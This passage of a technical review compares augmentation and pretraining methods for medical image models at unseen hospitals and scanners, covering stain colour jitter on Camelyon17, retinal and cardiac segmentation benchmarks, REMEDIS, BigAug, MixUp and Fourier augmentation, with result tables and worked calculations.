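Jitter and pretraining each removed about three-quarters of the errors at new hospitals when used alone, lowering the error rate from 34.8% to 9.5% and 8.6%, respectively. Using both lowered it to 5.1%. Jitter therefore improved accuracy by 25.3 points without pretraining but only 3.5 points with it. The smaller gain is still worthwhile because it removed about 40% of the remaining errors.

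Qu and Xie allow unlabelled images from the new hospitals in pretraining. The large gain from pretraining depends on these images, which wouldn't be available from a truly unseen hospital. Stain jitter needed no images from those hospitals, but the 90.5% result with jitter came from a supervised model. The experiment doesn't show how much jitter would add to an encoder pretrained only on slides from other hospitals. Jitter could well add more than 3.5 points, since such an encoder would have had no chance to adapt to the new stains.

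Qu and Xie suggest why targeted augmentation and pretraining on unlabelled images complement each other. A targeted augmentation can't turn a labelled image into every image found in the new setting. Stain jitter, for instance, changes colour but not slice thickness. Pretraining can link the images that the augmentation can't produce to those that it can.

DANN and CORAL, which are designed to make the network's features similar across hospitals, scored 64.5% and 62.3% at the new hospitals, no better than training on labelled images alone. This is consistent with the theoretical warning against removing every hospital-dependent feature.

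Qu and Xie trained a linear classifier on each pretrained encoder before fine-tuning the whole network, but skipped this step for networks without pretraining. The extra step is unlikely to explain a gain of 26 points, since it added only 0.9 points in a check on an astronomical task.

The two remedies don't always overlap. In that astronomical task, classifying stars and other objects by their changing brightness, masked pretraining alone raised accuracy on new objects from 61.3% to 67.8%, and targeted augmentation alone raised it to 67.5%. Using both raised it to 79.9%, more than the sum of the separate gains. The share of the data that Qu and Xie masked in pretraining mattered less. The combination beat either method alone at every share they tried, from 20% to 90%.

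Pretraining, by contrast, barely helped on photographs from wildlife cameras. The score at new cameras (macro F1, which gives every species equal weight) rose from 30.4 to 31.2 with pretraining, to 36.1 with a targeted augmentation that pasted animals onto other backgrounds, and to 36.9 with both. Qu and Xie attribute the weak effect of pretraining to unfavourable links between images, as in the connectivity theory. But the pretraining data could also explain the result, because this encoder had trained on ImageNet, whereas the Camelyon17 encoder had trained on unlabelled tissue slides.

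Connect Later shows that targeted augmentation helps in fine-tuning, but not that fine-tuning is the best stage for it. None of the four Camelyon17 conditions added stain jitter in pretraining. Adding it then might have made jitter in fine-tuning unnecessary, or it might have harmed other tasks where stain strength is informative.

### Retinal photographs: a small gain on unseen datasets

Augmentation in fine-tuning did much less for a retinal model. RETFound is a masked autoencoder pretrained on 904,170 photographs of the retina. Zhao, Mookiah and Trucco (2026), in *FunduSegmenter*, adapted it to outline the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the optic cup, the hollow at its centre. They froze RETFound's own weights and trained a decoder and small adapter layers with one of three settings:

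- **None:** no augmentation.
- **Spatial:** random rotation and flips.
- **Designed:** the spatial alterations plus blur, noise, and changes in brightness, contrast and gamma.

To test on unseen data, they divided the images into four groups by source, trained on three and tested on the fourth, rotating through all four. Boundary error in the table is the 95% Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gaps between the predicted and true outlines after excluding the most extreme 5%.

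| Augmentation | Dice, same dataset | Dice, unseen source | Boundary error, unseen source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.886 | 0.862 | 27.2 |
| Spatial | 0.904 | 0.867 | 23.8 |
| Designed | 0.905 | 0.863 | 24.1 |

In Zhao and colleagues' study, augmentation raised the Dice score by up to 0.019 within a dataset, but by no more than 0.005 on an unseen source. They used a single random seed, so a difference of 0.005 may be due to chance. The boundary error fell by about an eighth, which suggests that augmentation prevented some large mistakes that barely affect the overlap. The two sets of Dice scores cover partly different datasets, so the difference between them is not the OOD gap.

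The five extra alterations in the designed set brought no benefit on unseen sources, although they resemble differences between cameras more closely than flips do. This is possibly because Zhao and colleagues normalised the images after augmenting them. If they used each image's own average and spread, normalisation would have undone most of the random changes in brightness and contrast. Training on three sources may also have supplied some of the variety that augmentation would otherwise add. Two of the four sources come from one collection, REFUGE, so the test was probably easier when one of those was the unseen source.

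The choice of network had a larger effect than augmentation. TVConv, a supervised network that uses the fixed layout of images centred on the disc, scored 0.881 on unseen sources, 0.014 above the best version of FunduSegmenter.

The designed augmentations still helped the pretrained FunduSegmenter when the training and test images came from the same dataset, raising its Dice score by 0.019. They raised the score of DUNet, another supervised network, by 0.029. Zhao and colleagues did not train FunduSegmenter without RETFound's weights, so their results cannot separate the effect of masked pretraining from that of the new layers.

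### REMEDIS and the need for target data

Azizi and colleagues tested the whole sequence of stages, which they call REMEDIS, on a wider range of medical tasks. REMEDIS starts with a network trained on labelled photographs from Google's JFT collection, continues training it with SimCLR on unlabelled medical images, and then fine-tunes it on medical labels. The main supervised baseline also starts from JFT but skips the SimCLR stage.

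The table shows results in the new setting before any retraining and after retraining on all of that setting's labelled training data. Scores are AUROCs, except for skin conditions, which are scored by how often the correct diagnosis is among the model's top three. The last column is the advantage of REMEDIS over the supervised model before retraining, divided by the supervised model's improvement from retraining. It is therefore the share of the gap closed by the whole SimCLR stage, not by augmentation alone.

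| Task and new setting | Supervised, before | Supervised, after | REMEDIS, before | REMEDIS, after | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions, US to Australia | 0.755 | 0.844 | 0.763 | 0.864 | 9% |
| Diabetic eye disease, Thailand to Australia | 0.718 | 0.755 | 0.731 | 0.816 | 35% |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford to Maryland | 0.785 | 0.825 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 33% |
| Lymph-node cancer, breast to bowel patients | 0.791 | 0.905 | 0.876 | 0.958 | 75% |
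| Bowel-cancer survival, later patients | 0.664 | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.798 | 50% |
| Mammograms, UK to US | 0.711 | 0.734 | 0.725 | 0.750 | 61% |

The benefit varied greatly between tasks, and the highest percentages need careful interpretation. For mammograms, retraining improved the supervised model by only 0.023, so closing 61% of that gap is an improvement of 0.014. The survival task used later patients from the same institution, not patients from a new hospital.

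REMEDIS matched the best supervised results with 1% to 33% of the retraining data, depending on the task. On chest X-rays, it needed 1,179 labelled examples from the new setting to reach the lower end of clinicians' performance, while the supervised model needed 2,630. Retraining on all the data from the new setting still improved REMEDIS on every task, by 0.025 to 0.101.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of augmentation, because the SimCLR stage added medical images and a new objective along with its augmentations. For chest X-rays, it added unlabelled images from a second hospital, in Boston, which the supervised baseline was not trained on. Azizi and colleagues chose the pretraining augmentations by testing them on in-distribution data. They used crops, colour distortion, rotation and blur for every task. For X-rays and mammograms they added histogram equalisation, which evens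 out contrast, and for mammograms they also added elastic warping. They report that these additions improved performance, but augmentations chosen on in-distribution data may not be the best ones for a new site. In fine-tuning, they mostly used standard augmentations from earlier work and did not study each one separately.

### What each comparison changes

| Comparison | Intended difference | Other differences or limits |
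|---|---|---|
| SimSiam, SimCLR and DINO on chest X-rays | Objective | One augmentation recipe, chosen for SimSiam |
| Bundele and colleagues | Objective | One recipe; new tasks and image types, with labels |
| Moutakanni and colleagues | Pretraining augmentation | No change of hospital |
| Qu and Xie, with and without pretraining | Pretraining | Unlabelled images from the new hospitals; an extra training step |
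| Qu and Xie, with and without stain jitter after pretraining | Fine-tuning augmentation | Encoder could use images from the new hospitals |
| Zhao and colleagues | Fine-tuning augmentation | One random seed |
| Azizi and colleagues | SimCLR stage | More medical images, and new alterations with them |

Only the two fine-tuning comparisons vary augmentation alone and also test the models on data from new sources. The size of the benefit differs between them, but one used stain jitter on slides and the other used mostly generic alterations on retinal photographs.

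Neither compares the same alteration in pretraining and in fine-tuning. A direct test would pretrain on slides from outside the test hospital and compare stain jitter in pretraining only, in fine-tuning only, in both stages and in neither. It would be worth including both SimCLR and a masked autoencoder, because jitter in pretraining can make SimCLR less sensitive to stain variation, whereas a masked autoencoder may benefit from jitter only in fine-tuning.

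## Tissue slides from unseen hospitals: colour and stain augmentation

On Camelyon17, stain colour jitter raised a supervised tumour detector's accuracy at a new hospital by about 25 points, a far larger gain than augmentation produced on X-rays, ultrasound or retinal photographs. That result comes from one benchmark and a network trained from random weights. Networks that start from pretrained weights usually lose much less accuracy at a new hospital, so jitter can recover less.

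### The Camelyon17-WILDS test

Much of the evidence comes from Camelyon17-WILDS, a version of the Camelyon17 slides in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift. The task is to decide whether a 96 × 96 pixel patch of lymph node contains breast cancer that has spread. A patch counts as tumour if a pathologist marked any pixel in its central 32 × 32 square as tumour.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a training set of 302,436 patches from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. Another 33,560 patches from the same slides are used to measure accuracy on familiar data. The test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides at a fourth hospital, and the validation set comes from a fifth. Tumour and healthy patches are equally common in every set, so guessing gives 50% accuracy and a change in tumour prevalence can't explain a drop in accuracy.

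The familiar test patches come from the same slides and patients as the training patches, so the drop includes the effects of new slides and new patients as well as of a new hospital. Ten slides are also a small sample of one hospital's work, however many patches they yield.

The drop differs between hospitals too. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the benchmark's standard network, a DenseNet-121, with random flips. The network reached 96.6% on familiar data but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals.

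### How stain colour jitter works

A dye colours tissue by absorbing light, and the light that gets through falls exponentially as the amount of dye increases. Taking a logarithm turns brightness into absorption, and the absorptions of several dyes simply add up. Stain colour jitter uses this to change the dyes separately. In the version that Gao and colleagues used, it has three steps:

1. **Separate the dyes:** S = −log(x + ε) · M⁻¹
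2. **Perturb the amounts:** S′ = αS + β
3. **Recombine them:** x′ = exp(−S′M) − ε

Here x holds a pixel's red, green and blue values, and ε is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. M is a fixed matrix of how strongly each dye absorbs each colour. S holds the estimated amounts of three dyes: haematoxylin, eosin and DAB. These slides don't contain DAB, but including it makes M square. The method draws α at random between 1 − σ and 1 + σ, and β between −σ and σ. Gao and colleagues used strengths σ of 0.05 to 0.1.

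Suppose haematoxylin lets 40% of red light through at one pixel, so its absorption is −ln 0.40 = 0.916. Multiplying by α = 1.1 and adding β = 0 raises the absorption to 1.008, and the pixel now lets 36.5% through. Clear glass absorbs nothing, so α leaves it clear, and only β can add a faint tint. An ordinary brightness change would darken the stained pixel and the clear glass by the same proportion, but neither method moves cells or changes their shape.

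### Five augmentations on the same network

Gao and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 from random weights 20 times with each method. They used the same learning rate throughout, because it affected how the methods compared. MixUp blends two whole images and their labels, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. LISA applies either kind of mixing to images with the same label from different hospitals. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard errors in brackets.

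| Training | Familiar hospitals | Unseen hospital | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 89.3 (2.0) | 65.2 (2.6) | 24.1 |
| CutMix | 84.7 (2.6) | 60.9 (2.2) | 23.8 |
| MixUp | 86.9 (2.2) | 69.4 (2.1) | 17.5 |
| LISA | 91.0 (1.6) | 73.6 (1.4) | 17.4 |
| RandAugment | 94.9 (1.0) | 75.3 (1.7) | 19.6 |
| Stain colour jitter | 96.7 (0.1) | 90.5 (0.9) | 6.2 |

The drop can mislead here too: CutMix has a slightly smaller one than no augmentation, although it scored lower on both test sets.

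Stain colour jitter beat RandAugment by 15.2 points at the unseen hospital, far more than the standard errors could explain. MixUp and CutMix had effects of about four points in opposite directions, and both could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that mixing harms performance by combining the cell shapes of two images. The labelling rule may make CutMix worse, because the central square that decides the label covers only a ninth of the patch. A small pasted rectangle can therefore replace the whole square while CutMix barely changes the label.

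The exact share of the gap closed is unknown because there is no reference model trained at the unseen hospital. Such a model could score at most 100%, which is 34.8 points above the unaugmented network, so the gap is at most 34.8 points. Jitter gained 25.3 points and therefore closed at least 73% of the gap. By the same calculation, RandAugment, which usually includes some colour changes, closed at least 29%.

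Gao and colleagues used labelled images from the validation hospital to tune the methods and decide when to stop training. A developer without such images might get worse results. The standard errors also reflect only the randomness of training, not how much the result might change with ten other slides or another hospital.

### A much smaller gain with CLIP

The same jitter did less for CLIP, a large network that OpenAI pretrained on pairs of images and text. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it on the labelled patches, with five runs for each condition. Jitter raised accuracy at the unseen hospital from 96.0% (standard error 0.2) to 97.1% (standard error below 0.05). Accuracy on familiar data fell from 99.5% to 99.4%, so the gap between familiar data and the unseen hospital shrank from 3.5 points to 2.3.

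The small gain of 1.1 points removed just over a quarter of CLIP's errors at the new hospital, whereas jitter removed nearly three-quarters of the DenseNet's. This suggests that large-scale pretraining already provides much of the robustness to stain variation that jitter would otherwise add, but that jitter still helps somewhat.

But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. CLIP's network is much larger than the DenseNet and has a different design. Gao and colleagues did not train it from random weights for comparison. CLIP also isn't self-supervised in the usual sense, because the text paired with each image guides which features the network learns. That text often mentions colour, so training encourages CLIP to represent it, whereas training an encoder only to match recoloured views encourages it to ignore colour.

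The self-supervised encoder from Qu and Xie falls in between, with about 40% of its errors removed, but it had already been trained on unlabelled slides from the new hospitals. CLIP's pretraining did not use the benchmark's unlabelled slides, so in that respect its test is closer to the case of a truly new hospital.

### A colour cue that reversed

David Tellez and others introduced this kind of jitter in 2018 to help detect dividing cells. Tellez, Litjens and colleagues published the first large test of it in 2019, in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*. They trained 760 small supervised networks from random weights on slides from one Dutch hospital, Radboud in Nijmegen, and tested them on nine outside datasets covering four tasks. They compared colour augmentation with milder alterations and with stain normalisation, which recolours every image to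 match a common standard.

The table gives AUROC for tumour detection at the four other Camelyon17 centres, without normalisation. Each of the first four rows includes the alterations in the rows above it.

| Augmentation | Canisius-Wilhelmina | East Netherlands | Rijnstate | Utrecht |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and mirroring | 0.811 | 0.563 | 0.790 | 0.406 |
| Scaling, warping, noise and blur | 0.811 | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.214 |
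| Brightness and contrast | 0.899 | 0.634 | 0.741 | 0.177 |
| Light stain colour jitter | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.946 | 0.968 |
| Greyscale images, with brightness and contrast | 0.956 | 0.962 | 0.935 | 0.961 |

Without colour augmentation, the networks had an AUROC of 0.177 on the Utrecht slides, which is worse than guessing. They ranked a healthy patch above a tumour patch 82% of the time. They had evidently learned a cue from the Radboud slides that was reversed at Utrecht. The cue was probably colour, because the same kind of network scored 0.961 on greyscale versions of the slides. Stain jitter corrected the problem without removing colour entirely.

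Varying colour in some way mattered more than modelling the two dyes. Strong random changes in hue and saturation, which don't separate the dyes, gave an average AUROC of 0.947 over the nine datasets, compared with 0.949 for light stain jitter. Tellez and colleagues found hardly any difference between the two approaches. SimCLR's standard recipe for self-supervised training already includes strong colour distortion, so adding stain jitter may help less than it would for a supervised model trained only with flips.

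Every normalisation method did poorly without colour augmentation, and stain jitter with no normalisation ranked best overall.

### Thirty methods with a stronger starting point

The advantage of stain augmentation nearly disappears on Camelyon17 when ordinary training works well. *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 methods in 7,560 training runs, holding out each group of images in turn and training on the others. Nearly all the runs started from ImageNet weights, and the plain baseline also used standard augmentations.

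Their stain augmentation follows the same three steps, except that it estimates the dyes' colours from each image instead of using a fixed matrix. The "self-supervised start" is the encoder that Kang and colleagues pretrained on 19 million tissue patches. The table shows accuracy (%) on the held-out groups. The small versions contain 1% of the Camelyon17 patches and 3% of the HISTOPANTUM patches.

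| Training | Camelyon17 | Camelyon17, small | HISTOPANTUM | HISTOPANTUM, small | MIDOG22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.6 | 88.2 | 76.8 | 87.1 | 79.1 |
| Stain normalisation | 93.3 | 92.0 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 77.8 |
| Stain augmentation | 96.4 | 90.2 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 79.9 |
| Self-supervised start | 95.4 | 94.9 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 79.9 |

On the full Camelyon17 data, stain augmentation gained 0.8 points over plain training, less than its reported uncertainty of 0.9. The plain model scored 95.6%, 30 points above the unaugmented DenseNet. The ImageNet weights probably explain much of this gap, but these models were also trained with standard augmentations and data from a fourth hospital, and their scores are averaged over all five hospitals. CORAL, which scored 62.3% in Gao and colleagues' experiments, reached 96.0% here. A method's apparent value on this dataset therefore depends heavily on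 the model it is added to.

The 9.1-point gain on HISTOPANTUM is fragile, though it looks more impressive. Plain training scored 87.1% with 3% of the data but only 76.8% with all of it, which suggests that something went wrong in the full-scale runs, such as overfitting. With the 3% subset, stain augmentation did slightly worse than plain training.

HISTOPANTUM also tests a shift between cancer types. Its four groups are cancers of the bowel, uterus, ovary and stomach, and each includes slides from several centres. MIDOG22, where the task is to recognise dividing cells, has five tumour types from dogs and humans. Only Camelyon17 tests each model on a hospital missing from its labelled training data.

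Self-supervised pretraining had the highest average over the three full datasets, 88.9% against 87.4% for stain augmentation and 83.8% for plain training. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues caution that its HISTOPANTUM score is not a fair comparison, because both the pretraining patches and the test slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American collection. The result on the small Camelyon17 dataset, which has only 4,560 labelled patches, is more persuasive. There, self-supervised pretraining beat plain training by 6.7 points and stain augmentation by 4.7. The benchmark did not measure how much stain augmentation adds to a self-supervised encoder, because it never combined the two.

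An earlier survey, *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023), also ranked stain augmentation first among 28 methods on MIDOG22. The runners-up have the same F1 scores in both papers, so the results probably come from the same runs. The survey is therefore only weak additional support.

### Learned and frequency-based recolouring

A network can learn stain variation from slides, so researchers don't have to specify it themselves. *Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (Wagner, Khalili and colleagues, 2021) introduced HistAuGAN, which encodes an image's tissue structure and colour separately. A generator then redraws the same structure with a random colour in the style of a chosen hospital.

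The comparison covered HistAuGAN, geometric alterations and random changes in hue and saturation, but not stain colour jitter. Each classifier was a supervised network that started from pretrained weights and trained on data from one Camelyon17 hospital. HistAuGAN gave the best scores at all the other hospitals and the most consistent results. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model finds tumours without false alarms, had a standard deviation of 0.08 across test hospitals, compared with 0.14 for hue and saturation changes and 0.22 for geometric alterations.

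The comparison may favour HistAuGAN, because the generator that Wagner and colleagues released was trained on slides from all five hospitals. If the experiments used that generator, it indirectly exposed the classifiers to the test hospitals' colours, which the simpler methods did not do.

A learned generator can also alter the tissue shown in an image. A pathologist compared 20 lymph-node images with their recoloured versions and judged three of the new images unsuitable for diagnosis. The pathologist also rejected two of 20 recoloured images of breast tissue, which the generator had not trained on. Such errors could teach a classifier the wrong features. Jitter largely avoids this risk because it changes each pixel by a fixed formula.

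In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly replaced the frequency amplitudes of one slide with those of a slide from another training hospital, kept the original phases, and then blended in some of the second slide's pixels. This method needs no knowledge of dyes. They applied it while fine-tuning a SwAV encoder pretrained in the same way as Qu and Xie's.

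| Fine-tuning augmentation | Familiar hospitals | Unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 91.4% |
| Pixel blending only | 87.5% | 69.8% |
| Amplitude mixing only | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Both | 98.7% | 96.3% |

The gain is 4.9 points over the same encoder without augmentation, which is the fair comparison. Wang and colleagues also compare their 96.3% with 75.5% for RandAugment, but that model had no pretraining. Amplitude mixing alone did about as well as stain jitter on this type of encoder (94.9% in Qu and Xie's experiments). Pixel blending was very harmful alone but added one point when combined with amplitude mixing. That one-point gain is uncertain because the paper gives no standard errors for these scores.

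The measurements of how augmentation links the hospitals are less convincing. In the connectivity theory, a higher ratio α/γ should mean better transfer. The ratio was 7.50 without augmentation, 7.25 with stain jitter and 1.59 with RandAugment, although both augmentations improved accuracy in supervised training. However, the theory concerns augmentations used in pretraining, not supervised training. Some estimates of γ were also as low as 0.002, so tiny errors could change the ratio considerably.

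### When colour is evidence

Colour helps with diagnosis, so colour augmentation could remove useful information. Cancer nuclei often absorb more haematoxylin than normal ones, and patches crowded with tumour cells tend to look bluer. Part of the colour difference between tumour and healthy patches is therefore probably biological, even though Gao and colleagues treat stain colour as spurious. Jitter changes the whole patch in the same way, so it makes the absolute amount of dye unreliable but largely preserves the contrast between a dark nucleus and its neighbours.

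Over the nine outside datasets, greyscale images with brightness and contrast changes gave an average AUROC of 0.939, against 0.949 for colour images with light stain jitter. Tellez and colleagues conclude that colour carries useful information, but in these tasks it added only about 0.01 to AUROC. Colour augmentation also reduced performance on familiar slides by less than 1% on average. Most of these tasks depend heavily on the shape and arrangement of cells. Removing or altering colour would reduce performance much more where dye strength is itself the measurement, as when pathologists use a brown dye to judge how much of the protein HER2 a tumour produces.

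### What recolouring leaves unchanged

Scanners also differ in sharpness and image compression, and recolouring cannot imitate either. Tellez and colleagues argue that colour accounts for most of the difference between laboratories, because augmenting with noise, blur and warping helped little without colour changes. However, their test of blur was very weak, because the maximum standard deviation was 0.1, which barely alters an image if the unit is pixels, as is usual. They did not test compression.

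Wagner and colleagues suggest that HistAuGAN also captures blur and compression. They base this on a plot in which recoloured images from different hospitals mixed well, but the plot used only average colour values, which are a poor measure of sharpness.

Zamanitajeddin and colleagues found that the two Camelyon17 hospitals whose slides went through the same scanner were among the easiest to generalise to. That fits a scanner effect, though a shared scanner also makes colours more alike. The benchmark may understate differences in sharpness because its patches are at 0.5 micrometres per pixel, half the resolution of the slides Tellez and colleagues used. A model that needs fine detail inside nuclei could be more sensitive to the scanner.

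### Beyond Dutch lymph nodes

All five Camelyon17 hospitals are in the Netherlands, and every slide shows a lymph node from a breast-cancer patient. High accuracy on this dataset is therefore only modest evidence that a model will work at a hospital that prepares its tissue differently, treats a different patient population or looks for another disease.

Tellez and colleagues' other datasets extend the result somewhat. On prostate slides from an American hospital, light stain jitter gave an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.704 for brightness and contrast changes alone. On bowel tissue from Heidelberg, the corresponding figures were 0.895 and 0.761. All these networks were trained on slides from Radboud, so the experiments don't show whether the gains hold for networks trained on another hospital's slides.

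*MorphGen* (2025) reports results for models trained on one Camelyon17 hospital at a time and tested on other tissue collections. Augmentation consistently improved the baseline methods on two of these collections, BCSS and OCELOT. For the MorphGen model, which is designed to focus on cell shape, augmentation raised average accuracy across the Camelyon17 hospitals only from 95.4% to 95.6%. A model that already relies mainly on cell shape may gain little from recoloured slides.

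## Scans from unseen hospitals: intensity, mixing, frequency and synthetic images

X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound images contain no dyes, so stain colour jitter has no direct equivalent for them. Differences in how these images are acquired mainly affect contrast, noise, sharpness and resolution. Researchers have tried to imitate these differences by altering real scans, and have also trained networks on blended scans, scans with added frequencies and fully synthetic scans.

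Most of this work concerns segmentation, the outlining of organs or other structures. The segmentation networks all learned from labelled outlines, and none had self-supervised pretraining on medical scans, so the results are more relevant to fine-tuning than to pretraining.

### Stacking many alterations

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *When Unseen Domain Generalization is Unnecessary?*, made an early case for heavy augmentation. Their method, published in full in 2020 and now usually called BigAug, applies nine alterations in a row:

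(x̂, ŷ) = τ₉(… τ₂(τ₁(x, y)) …)

Here x is the scan, y is its outline, and each alteration τ has its own probability and strength. Sharpening, blur, noise and three kinds of brightness or contrast change affect only the scan. Rotation, scaling and warping also move the outline. Each probability was 0.5, so a training scan typically went through four or five alterations.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on datasets of only 8 to 26 scans to outline the prostate or left atrium on MRI, or the left ventricle on ultrasound. They tested each network on two or three other datasets. The encoder started from weights pretrained on ordinary 2D images.

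| Training | Average Dice, unseen datasets |
|---|---|
| Random crops only | 0.498 |
| Crops and rotation | 0.547 |
| Crops and contrast changes | 0.636 |
| Crops and the four best alterations | 0.749 |
| Crops and all nine alterations | 0.800 |
| Reference | 0.914 |

The nine alterations closed about 73% of the gap to the reference. This figure is rough because the reference combines published results from other networks with measurements of how well human readers agreed. On one left-atrium dataset, the Dice score was 0.044 with crops alone, at most 0.127 with any single addition, and 0.655 with all nine. Correcting one difference between two scanners may achieve little when they differ in several ways.

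The gain from BigAug was much smaller with more training data. Zhang and colleagues repeated the prostate experiment with 465 scans from medical centres around the world. On the three test datasets common to both experiments, BigAug raised the average Dice score from 0.651 to 0.840 with the small training set, but only from 0.874 to 0.898 with the large one. Training on the large set without BigAug therefore gave a higher score than training on the small set with it.

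Other teams had less success with BigAug. *Domain Generalization for Medical Imaging Classification with Linear-Dependency Regularization* (2020) reports that it worsened segmentation of spinal cord grey matter at its default settings and improved it somewhat after retuning. *Domain Generalization with Adversarial Intensity Attack for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) treated each of six prostate MRI sites in turn as the unseen one. BigAug raised the average Dice score only from 0.798 to 0.804, closing about 8% of the gap to the 0.866 achieved by networks trained on data from the test site.

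### The M&Ms heart challenge

The 2020 M&Ms (multi-centre, multi-vendor and multi-disease) challenge tested the same problem on a larger scale. Entrants had to outline the two ventricles and the heart muscle on MRI. They received labelled scans of 150 patients from Siemens and Philips machines at three centres. Half of the 200 test patients had been scanned on General Electric or Canon machines, for which there were no labelled training scans. *Automatic Segmentation of Left Ventricle in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Images* (2022) reports that the entrants' methods included extensive augmentation, frequency-domain augmentation, image generation and training against a network trained to identify the scanner.

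The winners, Full, Isensee and colleagues (2020), describe their method in *Studying Robustness of Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift in cardiac MRI*. They used nnU-Net, which automatically configures a segmentation network for a given dataset. Before the final test, they trained networks on each vendor's scans and tested them on the other vendor's. The table gives Dice scores averaged over both directions.

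| Network | Normalisation | Default augmentation | Heavy augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | Instance | 0.739 | 0.716 |
| 2D | Batch | 0.832 | 0.860 |
| 3D | Instance | 0.709 | 0.705 |
| 3D | Batch | 0.742 | 0.836 |

Heavy augmentation helped only with batch normalisation, not with instance normalisation, which is nnU-Net's default. Both methods rescale the network's internal features, but instance normalisation uses statistics from the current image alone, while batch normalisation uses statistics gathered over many training images. The experiment doesn't show why they interact with augmentation so differently. A team that tested heavy augmentation only on the default network would have concluded that it didn't help.

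Full and colleagues also trained the same networks on the same number of patients from the test vendor, which provides a well-matched reference. With batch normalisation and default augmentation, those networks scored 0.898 in 2D and 0.901 in 3D. Heavy augmentation therefore closed about 42% of the gap in 2D and 59% in 3D. These percentages are imprecise because each vendor had only 15 test patients. Most of the improvement came from training on Philips and testing on Siemens, where the 3D score rose from 0.620 to 0.796.

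A few labelled scans from the target vendor were a strong alternative. In another experiment, Full and colleagues gradually added such scans to the training set, and performance levelled off after about 15 patients.

In the final test, their entry averaged 0.89 on the two familiar vendors and 0.88 on the two new ones. It is unclear how much heavy augmentation contributed to this small gap, because the entry combined ten networks and the test included no matching entry without heavy augmentation.

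### MixUp and Fourier augmentation

Unlike the alterations above, MixUp and Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation (AFA) don't imitate scanner effects. Vaish, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations*, tested each by adding it to nnU-Net's eight standard augmentations, which are rotation, scaling, mirroring, noise, blur, simulated low resolution, gamma correction, and changes in brightness and contrast.

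MixUp blends two training scans and their outlines:

x_mix = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

y_mix = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The method draws the weight λ at random between 0 and 1 for each pair. If λ is 0.7 and a pixel shows heart muscle in the first scan but background in the second, its new label is 70% muscle and 30% background.

AFA works on the Fourier transform of a scan, X = F(x). It picks one frequency k at random, adds a random amount α to its coefficient, and converts the result back into an image:

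X′(k) = X(k) + α

x′ = F⁻¹(X′)

Changing one frequency coefficient adds regular stripes across the whole scan but leaves the outline the same. Each training step uses both the striped scan and a scan without added stripes, which doubles the computation. MixUp adds almost none.

Vaish and colleagues trained the heart networks on 100 patients from Dijon and tested them on 268 M&Ms scans. They trained the prostate networks on the Prostate158 dataset and tested them on 141 patients from ProstateX. In an appendix, they add a brain task (outlining the hippocampus) and a third method, CutMix, which here pastes the outline along with the image. They also distorted the test scans from the original sources in 14 artificial ways, each at five strengths. None of these exact distortions appeared in training, though some resemble the standard augmentations.

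The table gives Dice scores. "Distorted" means artificially distorted scans from the familiar source, and "new" means real scans from another source.

| Added to standard augmentation | Heart, distorted | Heart, new | Prostate, distorted | Prostate, new | Brain, distorted | Brain, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.801 | 0.870 | 0.730 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.780 |
| AFA | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.760 | 0.718 | 0.803 | 0.790 |
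| MixUp | 0.842 | 0.880 | 0.758 | 0.737 | 0.824 | 0.792 |
| MixUp and AFA | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.732 | 0.830 | 0.790 |
| CutMix | 0.799 | 0.883 | 0.718 | 0.772 | 0.780 | 0.794 |

On heart and prostate scans, AFA beat MixUp under artificial distortions, but MixUp beat AFA on real scans from new sources. The reversal is modest, since AFA's lead on distorted prostate scans was only 0.002, and MixUp was ahead in both tests on brain scans. The mismatch between the two tests is much clearer for CutMix, which did not improve results on distorted heart scans and worsened them on distorted prostate scans, but scored highest on scans from new sources for all three organs. Choosing an augmentation by a distortion test would therefore have ruled out CutMix, even though it worked best on real data.

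One likely reason is that scans from a new hospital also differ in anatomy, and CutMix varies the arrangement of anatomy more than its appearance. CutMix also suits segmentation better than the tumour-patch task on which it did poorly, because each pasted pixel keeps its correct label. Vaish and colleagues describe their additional experiments as preliminary.

MixUp was useful only as a supplement to the standard augmentations. Without them, it raised the score on distorted heart scans by just 0.005 and lowered the score on distorted prostate scans by 0.009. In the experiment on six prostate sites, it lowered the average Dice score from 0.798 to 0.792 and increased the boundary error (95% Hausdorff distance) from 8.2 to 12.3 mm, although it raised the score at the hardest site from 0.612 to 0.670. On tissue slides, its effect was small enough to be due to chance.

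### How much of the gap MixUp closed

Vaish and colleagues give a reference score for each of the first two organs, 0.882 for the heart and 0.826 for the prostate. The apparent share of the gap closed by MixUp is then:

- **Heart:** (0.880 − 0.870)/(0.882 − 0.870) = 83%
- **Prostate:** (0.737 − 0.705)/(0.826 − 0.705) = 26%

The heart percentage is higher only because the heart score had so little room to improve. In absolute terms, MixUp improved the prostate score three times as much as the heart score. These percentages also leave out whatever the standard augmentations had contributed, because the tests on new scans did not include an unaugmented network.

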